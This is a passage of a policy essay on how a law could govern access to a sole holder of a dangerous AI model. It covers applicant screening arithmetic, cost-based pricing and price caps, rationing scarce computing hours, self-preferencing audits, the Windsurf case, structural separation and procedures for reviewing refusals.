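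Without the screen, 50 malicious users causing $1 billion of harm each would do $50 billion of damage, about five times the benefits. The screen prevents $45 billion of that harm, while its wrongful refusals cost roughly $0.5 billion. However, the refused applicants bear that cost, and most of the benefit of screening goes to others.

*H* should include only the harm that the model adds. An attacker who could do the same damage with a downloadable model gains little from being admitted. Monitoring also reduces *H*. If each of the five admitted attackers would do $10 billion of harm, and the holder caught four of them before they did anything, the total would fall from $50 billion to $10 billion, only slightly more than the benefits. Admitting more customers would not help if the mix of applicants stayed the same, because doubling their number would double both the benefits and the harm.

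A stricter screen might make the service worth having again. Suppose it stopped 99% of malicious applicants but refused 30% of honest ones. It would admit half an attacker on average, so at $10 billion of harm per attacker, the expected harm would be $5 billion, against about $7 billion in benefits. But the holder would turn away nearly 3,000 honest applicants, which is a very large exception to a duty to serve.

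### Capabilities that could cause a catastrophe

Now suppose one malicious user could cause $1 trillion of harm, perhaps by starting a pandemic. With the original rate of wrongful refusals, the screen would have to stop about 99.98% of malicious applicants for the benefits to exceed the expected harm. This would be hard to confirm, because to be 95% confident, the holder would have to test the screen on almost 16,000 realistic fake attackers and find that it stopped every one.

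The people harmed by a mistake might have gained nothing from the service. A customer can accept a risk in return for a benefit, but the customer's neighbours did not agree to that risk.

For capabilities like these, a law should not give applicants a right to operate the model directly, even if the screening is fair. It could still require the holder to provide results. Suppose that a scanning service gave each honest customer only $700,000 of benefit but limited each malicious one to $50 million of harm. Serving all 10,000 customers without screening would then produce roughly $7 billion of benefit and $2.5 billion of harm. A duty to serve all comers would make sense again, because the scanning service would be less dangerous than direct access to the model.

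A duty to serve all comers works better for software repairs than for biology. A repair mostly helps the person who installs it, whereas the answer to an innocent-looking question about a virus might itself be dangerous. For biology, the duty might have to be limited to finished products such as vaccines.

### Nationality, research and hostile states

Nationality is an attractive criterion because it is simple. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are foreign and 20 of these are malicious, compared with 30 of the 9,000 domestic applicants. A foreign applicant is then six times as likely to be malicious, although 98% of foreign applicants are honest. The original screen would admit two foreign attackers and 931 honest foreigners. A ban on foreigners would exclude them all. If each attacker would cause $1 billion of harm, the ban would prevent $2 billion of harm and give up $0.93 billion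 of benefits.

The arithmetic can therefore favour banning a group that is almost entirely innocent, so it should not be the only test of undue discrimination. In practice, the holder would also have no reliable figures for malice by nationality, and a determined attacker could get around a ban by applying through a domestic front company. The better rule is to make the holder look for whatever makes some foreign applicants riskier, such as owners it cannot identify or a local law that would let the government seize their access. Applicants can sometimes reduce these risks, for example by running the work from another country. A ban as broad as the American order of June 2026 would be very hard to justify under this rule.

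Research poses a different problem because honest people can do harm. An academic might publish a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and criminals might then copy it. The screen would be right to classify the academic as honest, but that would not settle whether to allow the work.

Setting conditions on access is better than refusing it. In the nuclear-fuel case, a railway could ask for special trains if it showed that they were reasonable. The holder could similarly ask a researcher to work in supervised sessions or to delay publication until the software's maker had released a fix. But the holder would have to justify each condition, because it might also want to delay research that showed its own safeguards were weak.

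Few people would expect the holder to serve a hostile state's military hackers. The state's hospitals are a harder case. Their patients need protection as much as any others, but the government could order a hospital to hand over its logins to the AI. The holder would reduce this danger by offering the hospital only scans and repairs of its computer systems.

The law would also have to define a hostile state. A list of the home government's enemies would be simple but biased. A test based on conduct, such as having attacked civilian networks, would be fairer in principle. But if applied evenly, it might exclude agencies of the holder's own government or its allies, and a holder under that government's control would be unlikely to apply it evenly.

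### Who can choose neutral criteria?

Even a modest criterion for access can force a private company to make political choices. A holder that refuses to serve anyone likely to use the AI to undermine democracy has to judge which governments are democratic enough, and which side to supply when two rivals claim to govern the same country. If an old ally starts jailing its opposition, the company must decide when to stop serving it. A powerful autocracy might also threaten smaller countries until they shared what the company had given them.

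A simpler rule, such as serving "credible defenders" first, has the same difficulty. An American company might put the firms that run networks for American consumers first. Someone in a smaller country might put their own government's cybersecurity agency first, particularly if hackers could bring that government down. Neither view is unreasonable, but an unelected company that chooses between them is making something like foreign policy.

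This is a strong objection to letting the holder write its own criteria, but it applies to some criteria much more than others. The holder can check whether a firm has qualified testers and secure logins without taking a political side, because these are mostly matters of fact. A public body that has to defend its answer should decide whether a government is legitimate or a country is hostile. A statute could therefore leave the factual checks to the holder and forbid it to add political tests.

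A regulator would not be neutral either, because it would answer to voters in the holder's country. Foreign applicants might find it no less prejudiced than the company. An international panel would have a better claim to speak for everyone affected, but its members would disagree about which governments were hostile, which could delay decisions on applications for a long time.

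## Setting prices and rationing scarce capacity

A customer who passes the holder's screening can still lose access if the price is too high. Making the holder charge everyone the same price would not solve this, because it could charge its own businesses the high price too.

Suppose the holder owns a security-testing business that competes with outside firms. Each test takes an hour of the model's time, which costs the holder $20 including a fair return, and $30 of staff time. Clients pay $100 per test. If the holder charges every tester $90 an hour for the model, an outside firm spends $120 on each test and loses $20. The holder's testing business also loses $20 on paper, but its $90 payment stays within the company, so the company as a whole makes $50. Yoo concludes from this kind of case that a ban on discrimination cannot keep competitors in business without some control of prices.

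### Building a price from costs

To bring the $90 down to about $20, an American utility regulator would first work out how much revenue the holder needs in a year:

R = O + D + T + rB

R is the required revenue. O is operating cost, such as electricity and salaries. D is depreciation, the part of the cost of long-lived assets that the company charges to that year, and T is tax. B is the capital still invested, which is what the company paid for its assets minus depreciation so far. r is the yearly return the regulator allows on B to pay lenders and shareholders. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a guide from the association of American utility regulators, stresses that this return is authorised but not guaranteed. The price is R divided by expected sales.

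Say the holder has invested $10 billion in chips and in training its model, and spends $4 billion a year on operations. The regulator allows a 10% return and spreads the cost of the investment evenly over two years. If we ignore tax, the required revenue in the first year is

R = $4 billion + $5 billion + 10% × $10 billion = $10 billion

If the holder sells 500 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), the price is $20 an hour.

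This depends on an accurate sales forecast. If customers buy only 400 million hours, the holder collects $8 billion, and raising next year's price to make up the difference may drive away more customers. Forecasts can also be too low. Yoo describes small telephone companies that negotiated a charge per incoming minute when they received few calls, and then attracted free conference-call and chat lines. In one case, traffic rose from 15,000 minutes to 6.4 million in five months and brought in at least $10 million more than expected.

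AI companies usually charge by the token, not the chip-hour. At the prices Anthropic set for Project Glasswing, a scan that read 10 million tokens and wrote 2 million would cost $500, more than a typical attack cost in the British or Vals tests. A large company could easily afford either. Outsiders cannot tell how close such prices are to the cost of providing the service, and a regulator would need the holder's accounts to find out.

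### How long does a model last?

If the regulator spread the $10 billion over four years instead of two, first-year depreciation would fall to $2.5 billion. The required revenue would be $7.5 billion and the price $15 an hour, although the chips and the model would be the same. The table shows the price in each year if the equipment works for four years and sales stay at 500 million hours.

| Year | Cost spread over two years | Cost spread over four years |
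|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $15.00 |
| 2 | $19.00 | $14.50 |
| 3 | $8.00 | $14.00 |
| 4 | $8.00 | $13.50 |

If investors need a 10% return, they do equally well under either schedule, because the slower one compensates them for waiting. The choice mostly affects which customers pay and who loses if the equipment becomes obsolete early. The Wyoming Legislature's *Regulated Utility Annual Revenue Requirements (RR)* (2023) describes the "used and useful" rule, under which a regulator leaves idle assets out of the calculation. If better technology made everything obsolete after two years, investors would lose $5 billion under the four-year schedule. They would therefore press for the two-year schedule. But if the chips still worked after two years, the first customers would have paid for equipment that later customers used cheaply or that the holder moved to its own business.

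Misjudging an asset's life matters less for a power line. If a line lasts 38 years instead of the expected 40, the yearly depreciation should have been about 5% higher. But AI models can be out of date within months. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and early December 2026. Suppose $4 billion of our holder's investment went on training. Customers would pay $1 billion a year if that were spread over four years, or $4 billion if it were all charged to one year, a difference of $6 an hour. The regulator would also have to decide whether a new version replaced the old model or merely improved it, and the holder would know far more about that than the regulator.

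### "Just and reasonable" prices

American courts give regulators a good deal of freedom in disputes over prices. The leading case is *Federal Power Commission et al. v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered an order that a West Virginia gas company cut its charges by at least $3.6 million a year. The company wanted a return of at least 8% on $66 million, based on what it would cost to rebuild its property. The Commission started from what the company had spent and allowed 6.5% on $33.7 million.

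The Court upheld the order. The statute required "just and reasonable" rates but gave no formula, so the Court looked at the overall result rather than the method. Investors should earn about as much as they would from businesses with similar risks, and the company should be able to keep its credit and attract capital. Anyone who wants to overturn the regulator's order has a heavy burden of proof. An AI regulator could therefore choose a two-year or three-year life for a model without proving it exactly right, but a customer who thought the price too high would find the order as hard to overturn as the company would.

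The Court also explained why a regulator cannot base prices on what a company is worth, since its worth depends on the prices it can charge. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 valued it at nearly $1.5 trillion, according to the industry analyst Nick Patience. A 10% return on that would be about $150 billion a year. Investors presumably paid that much partly because they expected large profits.

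Another part of the gas dispute could easily recur with AI. For years the gas company had treated the cost of drilling wells as an operating cost, but it now wanted to count that money as capital. The Commission refused because customers would have paid for the same wells twice. The Court did not need to rule on this point. A laboratory that had treated its old training runs as operating costs might also try to count them as capital when price regulation began.

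For a sole holder, past spending is probably a better basis for prices than replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to build the system today, because past spending is easier to check. Yoo notes that replacement cost gives customers a better idea of whether to build their own system, but the excluded parties may not build their own. American regulators reasoned similarly about telephone poles, where nobody could realistically put up a second set.

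The allowed return also causes disputes. Ellis (2025), in *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital*, argues that American utilities overcharge the public and that the return should equal their cost of capital. In our example, each extra percentage point of return adds only 20 cents an hour, so the life of the model affects the price much more.

### Too many chips, or too few improvements

If the allowed return is too high, the holder gains by owning more equipment than it needs, a problem the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. If investors need 8% and the regulator allows 10%, every extra $1 billion of capital earns $20 million a year more than investors require. The holder might serve more customers by spending $200 million on engineers who make the model run faster, or $1 billion on chips. The engineers are cheaper, but their salaries are an operating cost and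 earn no return, so the holder has a reason to buy the chips.

With dangerous AI, the extra capital might also go into training a larger model. Customers would then be paying the holder a return for developing more dangerous capabilities, even though one argument for a sole holder was that it could develop them slowly. The regulator should therefore require its approval before large training runs, but it could be less strict about spare chips, which would at least shorten the wait for service.

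A *price cap* reduces the incentive to overspend. The regulator sets a maximum price for several years, and the holder keeps what it saves by cutting costs. A common version changes the price each year by inflation minus X, the yearly saving that the regulator expects. With a price of $20, inflation of 3% and X at 20%, next year's maximum is

$20 × (1 + 0.03 − 0.20) = $16.60

The holder would now want to hire the engineers. But X is a guess, and it could be very wrong in a field that changes this quickly. If the cost of an hour fell to $10, the holder would make an extra $6.60 on every hour it sold. Vipra and Korinek warn that political pressure for low caps can cause under-investment or worse service, and they doubt that regulators can know an AI monopolist's costs well. As a compromise, the holder could share unexpected profits with customers, for example by refunding half of the $6.60.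 The regulator would also have to cap the price of a finished task, or the holder could let a one-hour scan take two hours and charge for both.

### What competitors should pay

Outside security testers pose a special problem because they may take clients from the holder's own testing business. Under the *efficient component pricing rule*, which the economists Robert Willig and William Baumol developed, a competitor pays the holder's cost of providing access plus the profit the holder loses when the competitor takes a client.

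In the example of the $100 test, the hour costs the holder $20 and selling it means giving up a $50 profit, so the competitor pays $70. A firm that needs $25 of staff time spends $95 on a test and can undercut the holder, while a firm that needs $35 spends $105 and can't, so only firms that do the work more cheaply can enter. The holder earns the same profit whether it does the test itself or sells the hour, which gives it less reason to obstruct a competitor.

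The rule would work badly here on its own, because it protects the holder's $50 monopoly profit and leaves clients paying nearly $100. If the regulator first cut the price of the holder's own tests to their $50 cost, the holder would have no lost profit to be compensated for, and competitors would pay $20. The rule therefore makes sense only when someone also controls the price final customers pay.

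### Cheaper access for poor states and researchers

A company with high fixed costs can recover them with the least loss of sales by charging more to customers who will buy anyway. Yoo uses this point, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, to argue that a strict ban on charging different prices can be harmful. But the customers most certain to buy from a sole holder would include hospitals that feared an attack. Charging them more because they were desperate might be efficient, but an access duty should prevent it.

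Discounts are easier to defend. In NARUC's example from Washington, DC, low-income households do not pay the distribution part of their electricity bill, and other customers make up the difference. If our holder sold 50 million of its 500 million hours to poor states and academic researchers at $5 an hour, it would collect $250 million from them and need $9.75 billion from everyone else. The price for everyone else would rise from $20 to about $21.67 an hour.

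There is a good case for including researchers, since they may find faults in the model, which would protect everyone. The discount for poor states is less secure. Domestic customers would be paying for foreign ones, and their legislature could end the arrangement. Money from several governments might last longer, though foreign aid has often fallen short of what governments promised. In either case, the holder would have to stop recipients from reselling their discounted hours.

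### Who should pay for screening and safeguards?

Suppose it costs $10,000 to check each of 10,000 applicants and $400 million a year to monitor users. The total is $500 million, or $1 an hour if all customers share it. An application fee of $10,000 would cover the checks, but it might deter a village clinic while hardly affecting a bank.

Regulators usually try to charge costs to the customers who cause them. This would be reasonable for a company that needed extra checks because its ownership was complicated, but less reasonable for a researcher whom the holder allowed to work only in supervised sessions. The holder could charge so much for the sessions that the researcher gave up, much as a railway might make shipping nuclear waste too expensive by insisting on special trains. General safeguards mostly protect people who are not customers, which is an argument for paying for some of them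 from taxes.

A price cap should not cover spending on safeguards, because the holder would then keep every dollar it saved by monitoring less. Utilities sometimes recover a particular cost through a separate charge, called a *rider*, and the regulator compares the amount collected with actual spending each year. An AI regulator could do the same and require refunds of any money the holder did not spend on safeguards. NARUC warns that guaranteed recovery gives a company less reason to control costs, but when a model can break into networks, spending somewhat too much on monitoring is a smaller problem than monitoring too little.

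### Is computing power scarce?

Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that companies could run models for additional users very cheaply. Leicht's 2026 essay on access to frontier AI, *Cut Off*, argues that serving another user of the most advanced models is expensive because it takes so much computing power. Both can be right, because a request may be cheap compared with training the model, but when all the chips are busy, serving one customer means making another wait. Leicht adds that greater efficiency makes existing capabilities cheaper, but the newest model, which defenders need, remains expensive.

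Computing power was in demand in late 2026. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites an estimate that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These limits included the allowances in customers' plans, so the survey probably overstates the physical shortage.

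There were also signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers thought some startups had rented too much. On 30 November, Parekh (2026) described in the technology newsletter *AI* Anthropic handing back chips and SpaceX cutting the rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. According to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, Sam Altman warned that several chipmakers might be counting on the same orders, although he thought supply was still behind demand.

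Leicht's claim about cost is therefore better supported than any prediction of a permanent shortage. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint on frontier AI. But a sole holder could use only well-guarded servers, because putting a dangerous model's weights in a poorly guarded data centre would risk theft. It might run short while other companies had spare chips, so an access law would need rationing rules that applied whenever demand exceeded capacity.

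### Dividing 500 million hours

Suppose approved customers want 800 million hours at the reviewed price of $20, and the holder has 500 million. In an ordinary market, the price would rise until customers wanted only 500 million hours. If the regulator keeps the price at $20, someone has to decide which customers go without.

The law would first have to define capacity. AI companies constantly move computing power between projects. Google, for example, reportedly cut the allocation of a prominent researcher's team in favour of another project. A sole holder could create a shortage by using more chips to train its next model. Customers would need a guaranteed minimum number of computing hours, since a share of the holder's leftover capacity might be very small.

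A queue is the simplest way to divide the hours. But if unmet requests carry over, the backlog after one year is 300 million hours, which would take the holder more than seven months to clear. A hospital that discovered an attack today would wait behind a retailer's routine scan. The first places would also tend to go to well-connected companies that heard about the service early.

*Pro-rata* shares would give every customer 62.5% of what it asked for, which rewards exaggeration. If the customers responsible for half the demand doubled their requests, total requests would rise to 1.2 billion hours and every customer would get about 42% of what it asked for. The customers that exaggerated would then get about 83% of what they needed, while the honest ones would get 42%. Pro-rata shares would also leave jobs unfinished, and some work is of little use unless the holder finishes it. If the model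 scans only part of a customer's code, for example, an attacker needs only one flaw in the rest.

An auction would discourage exaggeration, because customers would have to pay for what they asked for. But banks would outbid clinics, and rich countries would outbid poor ones. If the price settled at $45, the holder would collect $22.5 billion, which is $12.5 billion more than its required revenue. Letting it keep the excess would defeat the purpose of reviewing prices and give it a reason to keep capacity scarce.

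Giving defenders priority would put the hours where they prevented the most harm. The maintainers of a widely used program should probably come before a company scanning software that only it uses. But everyone would claim to be an important defender. Leicht expects that the US government might put American firms first, as some politicians proposed to do with American chips. The rules should therefore rank kinds of work regardless of the customer's nationality, and an outside body should check a sample of claimed emergencies afterwards.

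A combination would probably work better than any single rule. The regulator might divide the hours like this:

| Use | Hours | Price per hour | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and widely used software | 150 million | $20 | $3 billion |
| Poor states and researchers | 50 million | $5 | $0.25 billion |
| Basic allowances for other approved customers | 200 million | $20 | $4 billion |
| Auction | 100 million | $45 | $4.5 billion |

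The auction price is only a guess, but on these figures the holder would collect $11.75 billion. That would cover its required $10 billion, including the discount, and leave $1.75 billion for more chips. The regulator should leave chips bought with this money out of B, as regulators usually do with equipment that customers have paid for, so that the holder does not earn a return on money its investors did not provide.

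Some customers could also wait. Electricity companies often charge less at night, and the holder could do the same for routine scans if it had idle chips then.

The best long-run answer to a shortage is more capacity. Yoo warns that holding down prices can make shortages last, because high profits attract new investment. This argument is weaker where the law forbids new suppliers, because only the holder could expand, and a monopolist often earns more by keeping supply short. The regulator would therefore need the power to order expansion and allow a fair return on it. The statute in the *Hope* case gave the Federal Power Commission a similar power to make gas companies extend their transport facilities. Foreign states might help by offering sites and electricity for data centres in return for access.

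### Is AI too varied for price regulation?

The calculations above treat an hour of the model as identical for every customer. Yoo thinks common carriage works best for commodities like this. If quality varies, the regulator has to decide whether two customers are buying the same thing and, if not, how much the difference is worth. The company can also respond to a lower price by reducing quality. Yoo cites studies of American cable television which found that regulation lowered the price of basic service, but that the price rose after adjusting for changes in the number and quality of channels.

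AI services vary widely. One bank might use the latest version with instant replies, while another uses an older, slower version that spends longer on each problem. The banks might also have different limits on what they can ask. Even if the regulator set a sensible price, the provider and its customers could argue about everything else. American law once required cable companies to lease channels to outsiders, but hardly anyone used this right because the two sides kept disagreeing about prices and other terms.

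This is good evidence that price regulation of AI would be crude. But Yoo mainly discusses internet access, where several companies may compete, and he accepts that regulation can be worthwhile if a market would otherwise perform badly enough. Customers of a sole holder could not go elsewhere if they thought the regulated service was poor, but without regulation they would face the same monopolist with no limit on its prices. For most of them, a regulated price that was wrong by 30% would still be much better than the $90 hourly price.

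The regulator could also concentrate on pricing a standard service, such as a scan of a million lines of code that must find a certain share of flaws planted by testers. This would be closer to a commodity than an hour of unrestricted use. The holder might respond by moving its best features into a more expensive, unregulated service, as economic models of partly regulated companies predict. To prevent this, the law would have to require that the standard scan use the holder's best model and make the test harder as models improved. Security firms and researchers would gain less because they need direct use of the model, which is much harder to standardise.

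## Stopping the holder from favouring itself, and reviewing its refusals

Charging everybody $20 an hour would not stop the holder from favouring its own security-testing business, because it could give outside testers worse service. In the earlier example, an outside firm spent $20 on the model and $30 on staff for each test. If the holder slowed the model for outsiders so that each test took 14% longer, and their staff had to wait for it, the test would cost them $57 instead of $50. The holder's business would still spend $50, though both paid the published hourly price.

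### A worse service at the same price

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) argues that an AI company that wants to hold back competitors will probably do it by giving them worse service. ("Inference" means running a trained model to answer requests.) Outsiders cannot see who is ahead of them in the queue, and the company can blame any difference on safety or a shortage of chips. The paper cites research predicting that a company can do better by keeping competitors "living but not thriving" than by driving them out, because customers still have a wide choice of products but the company's own face little competition.

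A sole holder could use several methods against an outside tester:

| Method | What happens to the outside tester | What an auditor could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Slower responses | Its scans wait in a longer queue | Time taken by similar requests |
| Lower limits | It can test only one client at a time | Quotas and rejected requests |
| Older versions | It gets last spring's model | The version that answers each user |
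| Withheld features | Its model cannot read a large program in one go | The features each account can use |
| Late releases | The holder's testers get a new version three months earlier | Dates of first use |
| Steering | The holder's AI assistant sends hospitals to the holder's testers | Records of the services it considered and chose |

Besanson and Celani propose three duties. The company would have to serve outsiders as well as it serves its own products, unless real costs or risks explain the difference. When its AI passed a task to another service, it would have to record the options, the choice, and whether a business relationship influenced the choice. It would also have to offer similar buyers the same terms and settle disputes quickly.

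The duties would apply only to a company that competes with businesses that depend on it, such as a sole holder with a testing business. They would not apply to an international body without products of its own, even if it gave the fastest service to the states that funded it. An access law should cover that kind of favouritism too.

To check for slow service, an auditor would repeatedly compare the company's own products with outside accounts, using similar requests in the same region and at the same service level. The auditor would measure how long the slowest responses take, for example by the time within which 95% of requests finish, and how often the company rejects requests. A gap of more than about 15% over seven days would be a warning sign unless the company had documented a good reason for it. The auditor would not need the model's weights or anyone's private data.

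So far this is only a design, and Besanson and Celani did not measure any company's service. They offer 15% as an example of a practical threshold, and the 14% slowdown described above would pass because it is below that.

The holder's own product may be faster than outsiders' for innocent reasons, either because it runs in the same building as the model or because outside requests go through extra safety filters. An auditor could spend months arguing about how much of the gap these reasons explain. It would be simpler to require the holder's testing business to use the same accounts, filters and queue as everyone else.

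Quality is harder to measure than speed. An auditor could plant 100 flaws in code that the holder's testing service scans and 100 similar flaws in code scanned through an outside account. If the first scan found 90 and the second found 80, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty even if the service was identical. An auditor who ran this test every week would raise two or three false alarms a year. With 1,000 flaws in each set, a gap of 900 to 800 would almost certainly be real. The holder could treat the tests better than ordinary work if it recognised them, so auditors should send them through the accounts of real customers who agree to help.

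### Windsurf and the neutrality rule

In 2025 Anthropic disadvantaged a customer much more openly. Windsurf sold a coding agent, a program that writes and reviews software on request. Windsurf relied heavily on Claude and competed with Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the episode mostly from press reports. It was written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre.

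By April 2025 Windsurf's annual recurring revenue had reached $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the two companies had agreed on a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending Windsurf's access to Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

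Both explanations may be true, and few companies would want to supply their main competitor. But Windsurf lost its supply over a purchase that OpenAI never completed. Google instead hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. Windsurf could still offer its users other companies' models, whereas a security tester that depended on a sole holder would have no other supplier.

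Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule to prevent this. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”*, the rule would apply to AI companies "that make available an API for external parties". An API is the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The rule would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination among similarly situated users" in access, delay, cost or quality.

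The sample statute in the report would apply to most of the methods in the table above, because it also covers usage limits, reliability and which versions are available. A company could not put its own affiliates first when computing power was short, nor could it use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. It would also have to publish its prices, its policies on denying service and its rules for deciding who gets priority. It could still charge more for faster service if this did not discriminate unreasonably.

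Ramzanali and Rajan are confident that this rule would have protected Windsurf. It probably would have, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main competitor was not similarly situated to its other customers.

The rule would do less to restrain a sole holder. It would not apply to a holder that never offered its model to outsiders. It also has broad exceptions. A company would not have to serve anyone controlled by a foreign adversary, or anyone on a US government list of national security, intelligence or law enforcement risks. The company could also act against malicious or illegal activity and take steps to prevent security incidents. A seller of a coding model would rarely need these exceptions, but a holder of a model that can break into networks could cite them in almost every refusal. The rule would therefore depend on someone being able to check whether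 the stated danger was real.

The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the platforms it covers from favouring their own products. But the European Commission decided not to extend the Act to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

### Keeping the holder out of its customers' business

Ramzanali and Wheeler object to AI companies using control of a model against competing applications, but not to their building applications of their own. A stronger remedy is *structural separation*, which forbids the provider of an essential input from competing with the customers who depend on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, barred American railways from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake, except for one commodity. A railway with no stake in a coal mine had no reason to delay coal from other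 mines.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, prefer separation partly because it is easier to enforce. To enforce a neutrality rule, a regulator has to examine how the company treats each customer or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on. With separation, the regulator mostly needs to know which businesses the company is in. They mainly want to separate cloud computing, the rented computers on which AI runs, from the models and applications that use it. They suggest equal-treatment rules for access to the models themselves. They also point out that a separated company can still pick its customers or overcharge them, so a duty to serve is still needed.

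Separation would conflict with the safest way for a sole holder to provide access, which is to run the model itself and give customers only the results. A holder that scans a bank's code this way is doing much the same work as an outside tester. If the law barred the holder from testing, the bank would have to hire a firm that used the model directly, and more people would be able to operate a dangerous tool. A compromise would let the holder sell basic scans at a reviewed price but bar it from any service built on them, such as advising clients or guarding their networks.

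Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposed a much wider separation in October 2026. Her National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the main limits. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It would have to stay out of search engines and social networks, and it could not own businesses such as banks, retailers or drug makers. The act would also ban overlapping boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundles. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and charters would need renewal every ten years. A company that used its dominance to suppress competitors could face an order to split up.

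In late November, Jayapal had not yet turned this framework into a bill. It does not define "AI company" or explain how the limits would apply to particular corporate structures. If security testing counted as part of running an AI system, the holder could keep its testing business and still have a reason to slow down competitors. The main penalty is that companies that do not comply would "get shut down", according to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Shutting down a sole holder would cut off every hospital and bank that relied on it, so the threat might not be credible.

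One forum proposal would bar the holder from selling anything to the public, so it would have no products of its own to favour. A single project would do the *pre-training*, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, and assess the result for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the model, build products from it and compete to sell access. The project would also have no domestic competitor to race, because nobody else could increase the computing power used in pre-training.

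The proposal partly assumes that the project could not charge monopoly prices, but the companies would have nowhere else to get a model, so a regulator would still have to review what they paid. The proposal would also weaken the security case for a sole holder. If each company received the weights, thieves could steal them from at least six more places. The companies could instead adapt the model on the project's servers, but the experts Hurel and colleagues consulted considered permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access.

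The holder's customers could also own it jointly. Narechania and Sitaraman note that American legislatures once gave the customers of some monopolies, such as turnpikes and canals, much of the voting power in the company. Customers who own the holder have little reason to overcharge themselves, but they may still shut out everyone else, as the railways that jointly controlled the St Louis crossings did until the Supreme Court intervened.

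### The holder's own use of its best model

Even if the holder sold only access and treated every customer equally, it could still use its best model for itself. It could repair its own software months before anyone else, look for weaknesses in a critic's network, plan its lobbying, or speed up work on the next model.

Ramzanali and Rajan mention the provider's "own uses" when they explain their principle, but their sample statute compares how the provider treats its customers, including companies it owns, so a research team inside the holder might not be covered. Structural separation limits what the holder can sell. Jayapal's framework would require approval of high-risk systems before release, but a company might avoid this by never releasing its best model. The forum proposal explicitly lets the project make AI agents for its own research.

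A ban on internal use would be impossible, because the holder has to run a new model to find out whether it is dangerous. A law could instead list permitted uses, such as testing, protecting the weights and approved research. The holder would keep records of every internal session, and outside inspectors would read a sample. If the holder found a serious flaw in other people's software, it would have to tell the maintainers. Once it began using a new version for anything beyond testing and security, the law might give it 30 days to offer customers results from that version.

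These rules would catch a team that openly used the model for a forbidden purpose. They would work less well against an employee who got an answer during a legitimate test and used it elsewhere, because the records would show only the test. They would also be hard to apply to the holder's government. If the government wanted the kind of help with cyber operations that Anthropic reportedly gave the National Security Agency, it could exempt that work from inspection.

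### A complaint, step by step

The small testing firm that the holder refused in the earlier example would need a faster remedy than a lawsuit. The process should start with a written refusal. The holder could otherwise leave an application unanswered for months, so the law might treat ten days of silence as a refusal. It should do the same when the holder offers a much lower limit or an older version than the firm requested.

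The holder would then have a few days to give its reasons, including which criterion the firm failed and the facts behind that judgment. Some disputes would end there, for instance if the holder had confused the firm with another of a similar name. The holder should have to keep to these reasons unless it discovered something new. Otherwise, it could invent another danger each time the firm answered the last one.

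If the firm still objected, an independent reviewer would decide within about three weeks. The reviewer would need technical staff and the files on applicants that the holder had accepted. For example, the holder might have refused the firm because only one of its testers had a recognised certificate. If it had accepted three other firms with the same shortcoming, including one that it partly owned, the certificate was probably an excuse. The holder should have to justify the refusal, since it has the files.

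The firm may be losing clients during the review, so it would want interim access. This is reasonable for an existing customer such as Windsurf. The holder should have to keep serving that customer unless the holder has evidence of immediate danger, in which case it could suspend access first and justify the suspension within a day or two.

A new applicant, by contrast, should not automatically get direct access to the model while its appeal is reviewed, even though most refusals are mistakes. In the earlier screening example, the holder refused about 498 honest applicants and 45 malicious ones. If all of them appealed and got direct access during the review, the honest applicants might gain about $0.5 billion, at $1 million each, while the malicious ones could cause $45 billion of harm, at $1 billion each. The reviewer could instead let the firm submit code for the holder to scan, after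 confirming that the firm's clients own the code.

If the firm won, the reviewer would order access on the same terms as similar firms and make the holder pay for business the firm lost through an unjustified refusal. Publishing the decision, without confidential details, would help the next applicant. Repeated violations need a larger penalty, because a holder might willingly compensate one small firm to keep that firm out of its market. Besanson and Celani suggest tying penalties to the revenue from running the model.

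None of this helps a firm that is too frightened of the holder to complain. A trade association should be able to complain on behalf of several members without naming them, and the regulator should be able to open a case based on what its own audits find.

### When the reasons are secret

Some reasons for refusing access would be dangerous to reveal. For example, if an intelligence agency warned the holder about a firm, explaining the refusal could expose the agency's source. Or if the holder refuses to let anyone test a certain industrial controller because the model can break into every controller of that type, attackers could learn from an honest refusal letter that those controllers are vulnerable.

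The law could handle secret evidence in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the applicant | The reviewer, with an outline for the applicant | The outline may be too vague to answer |
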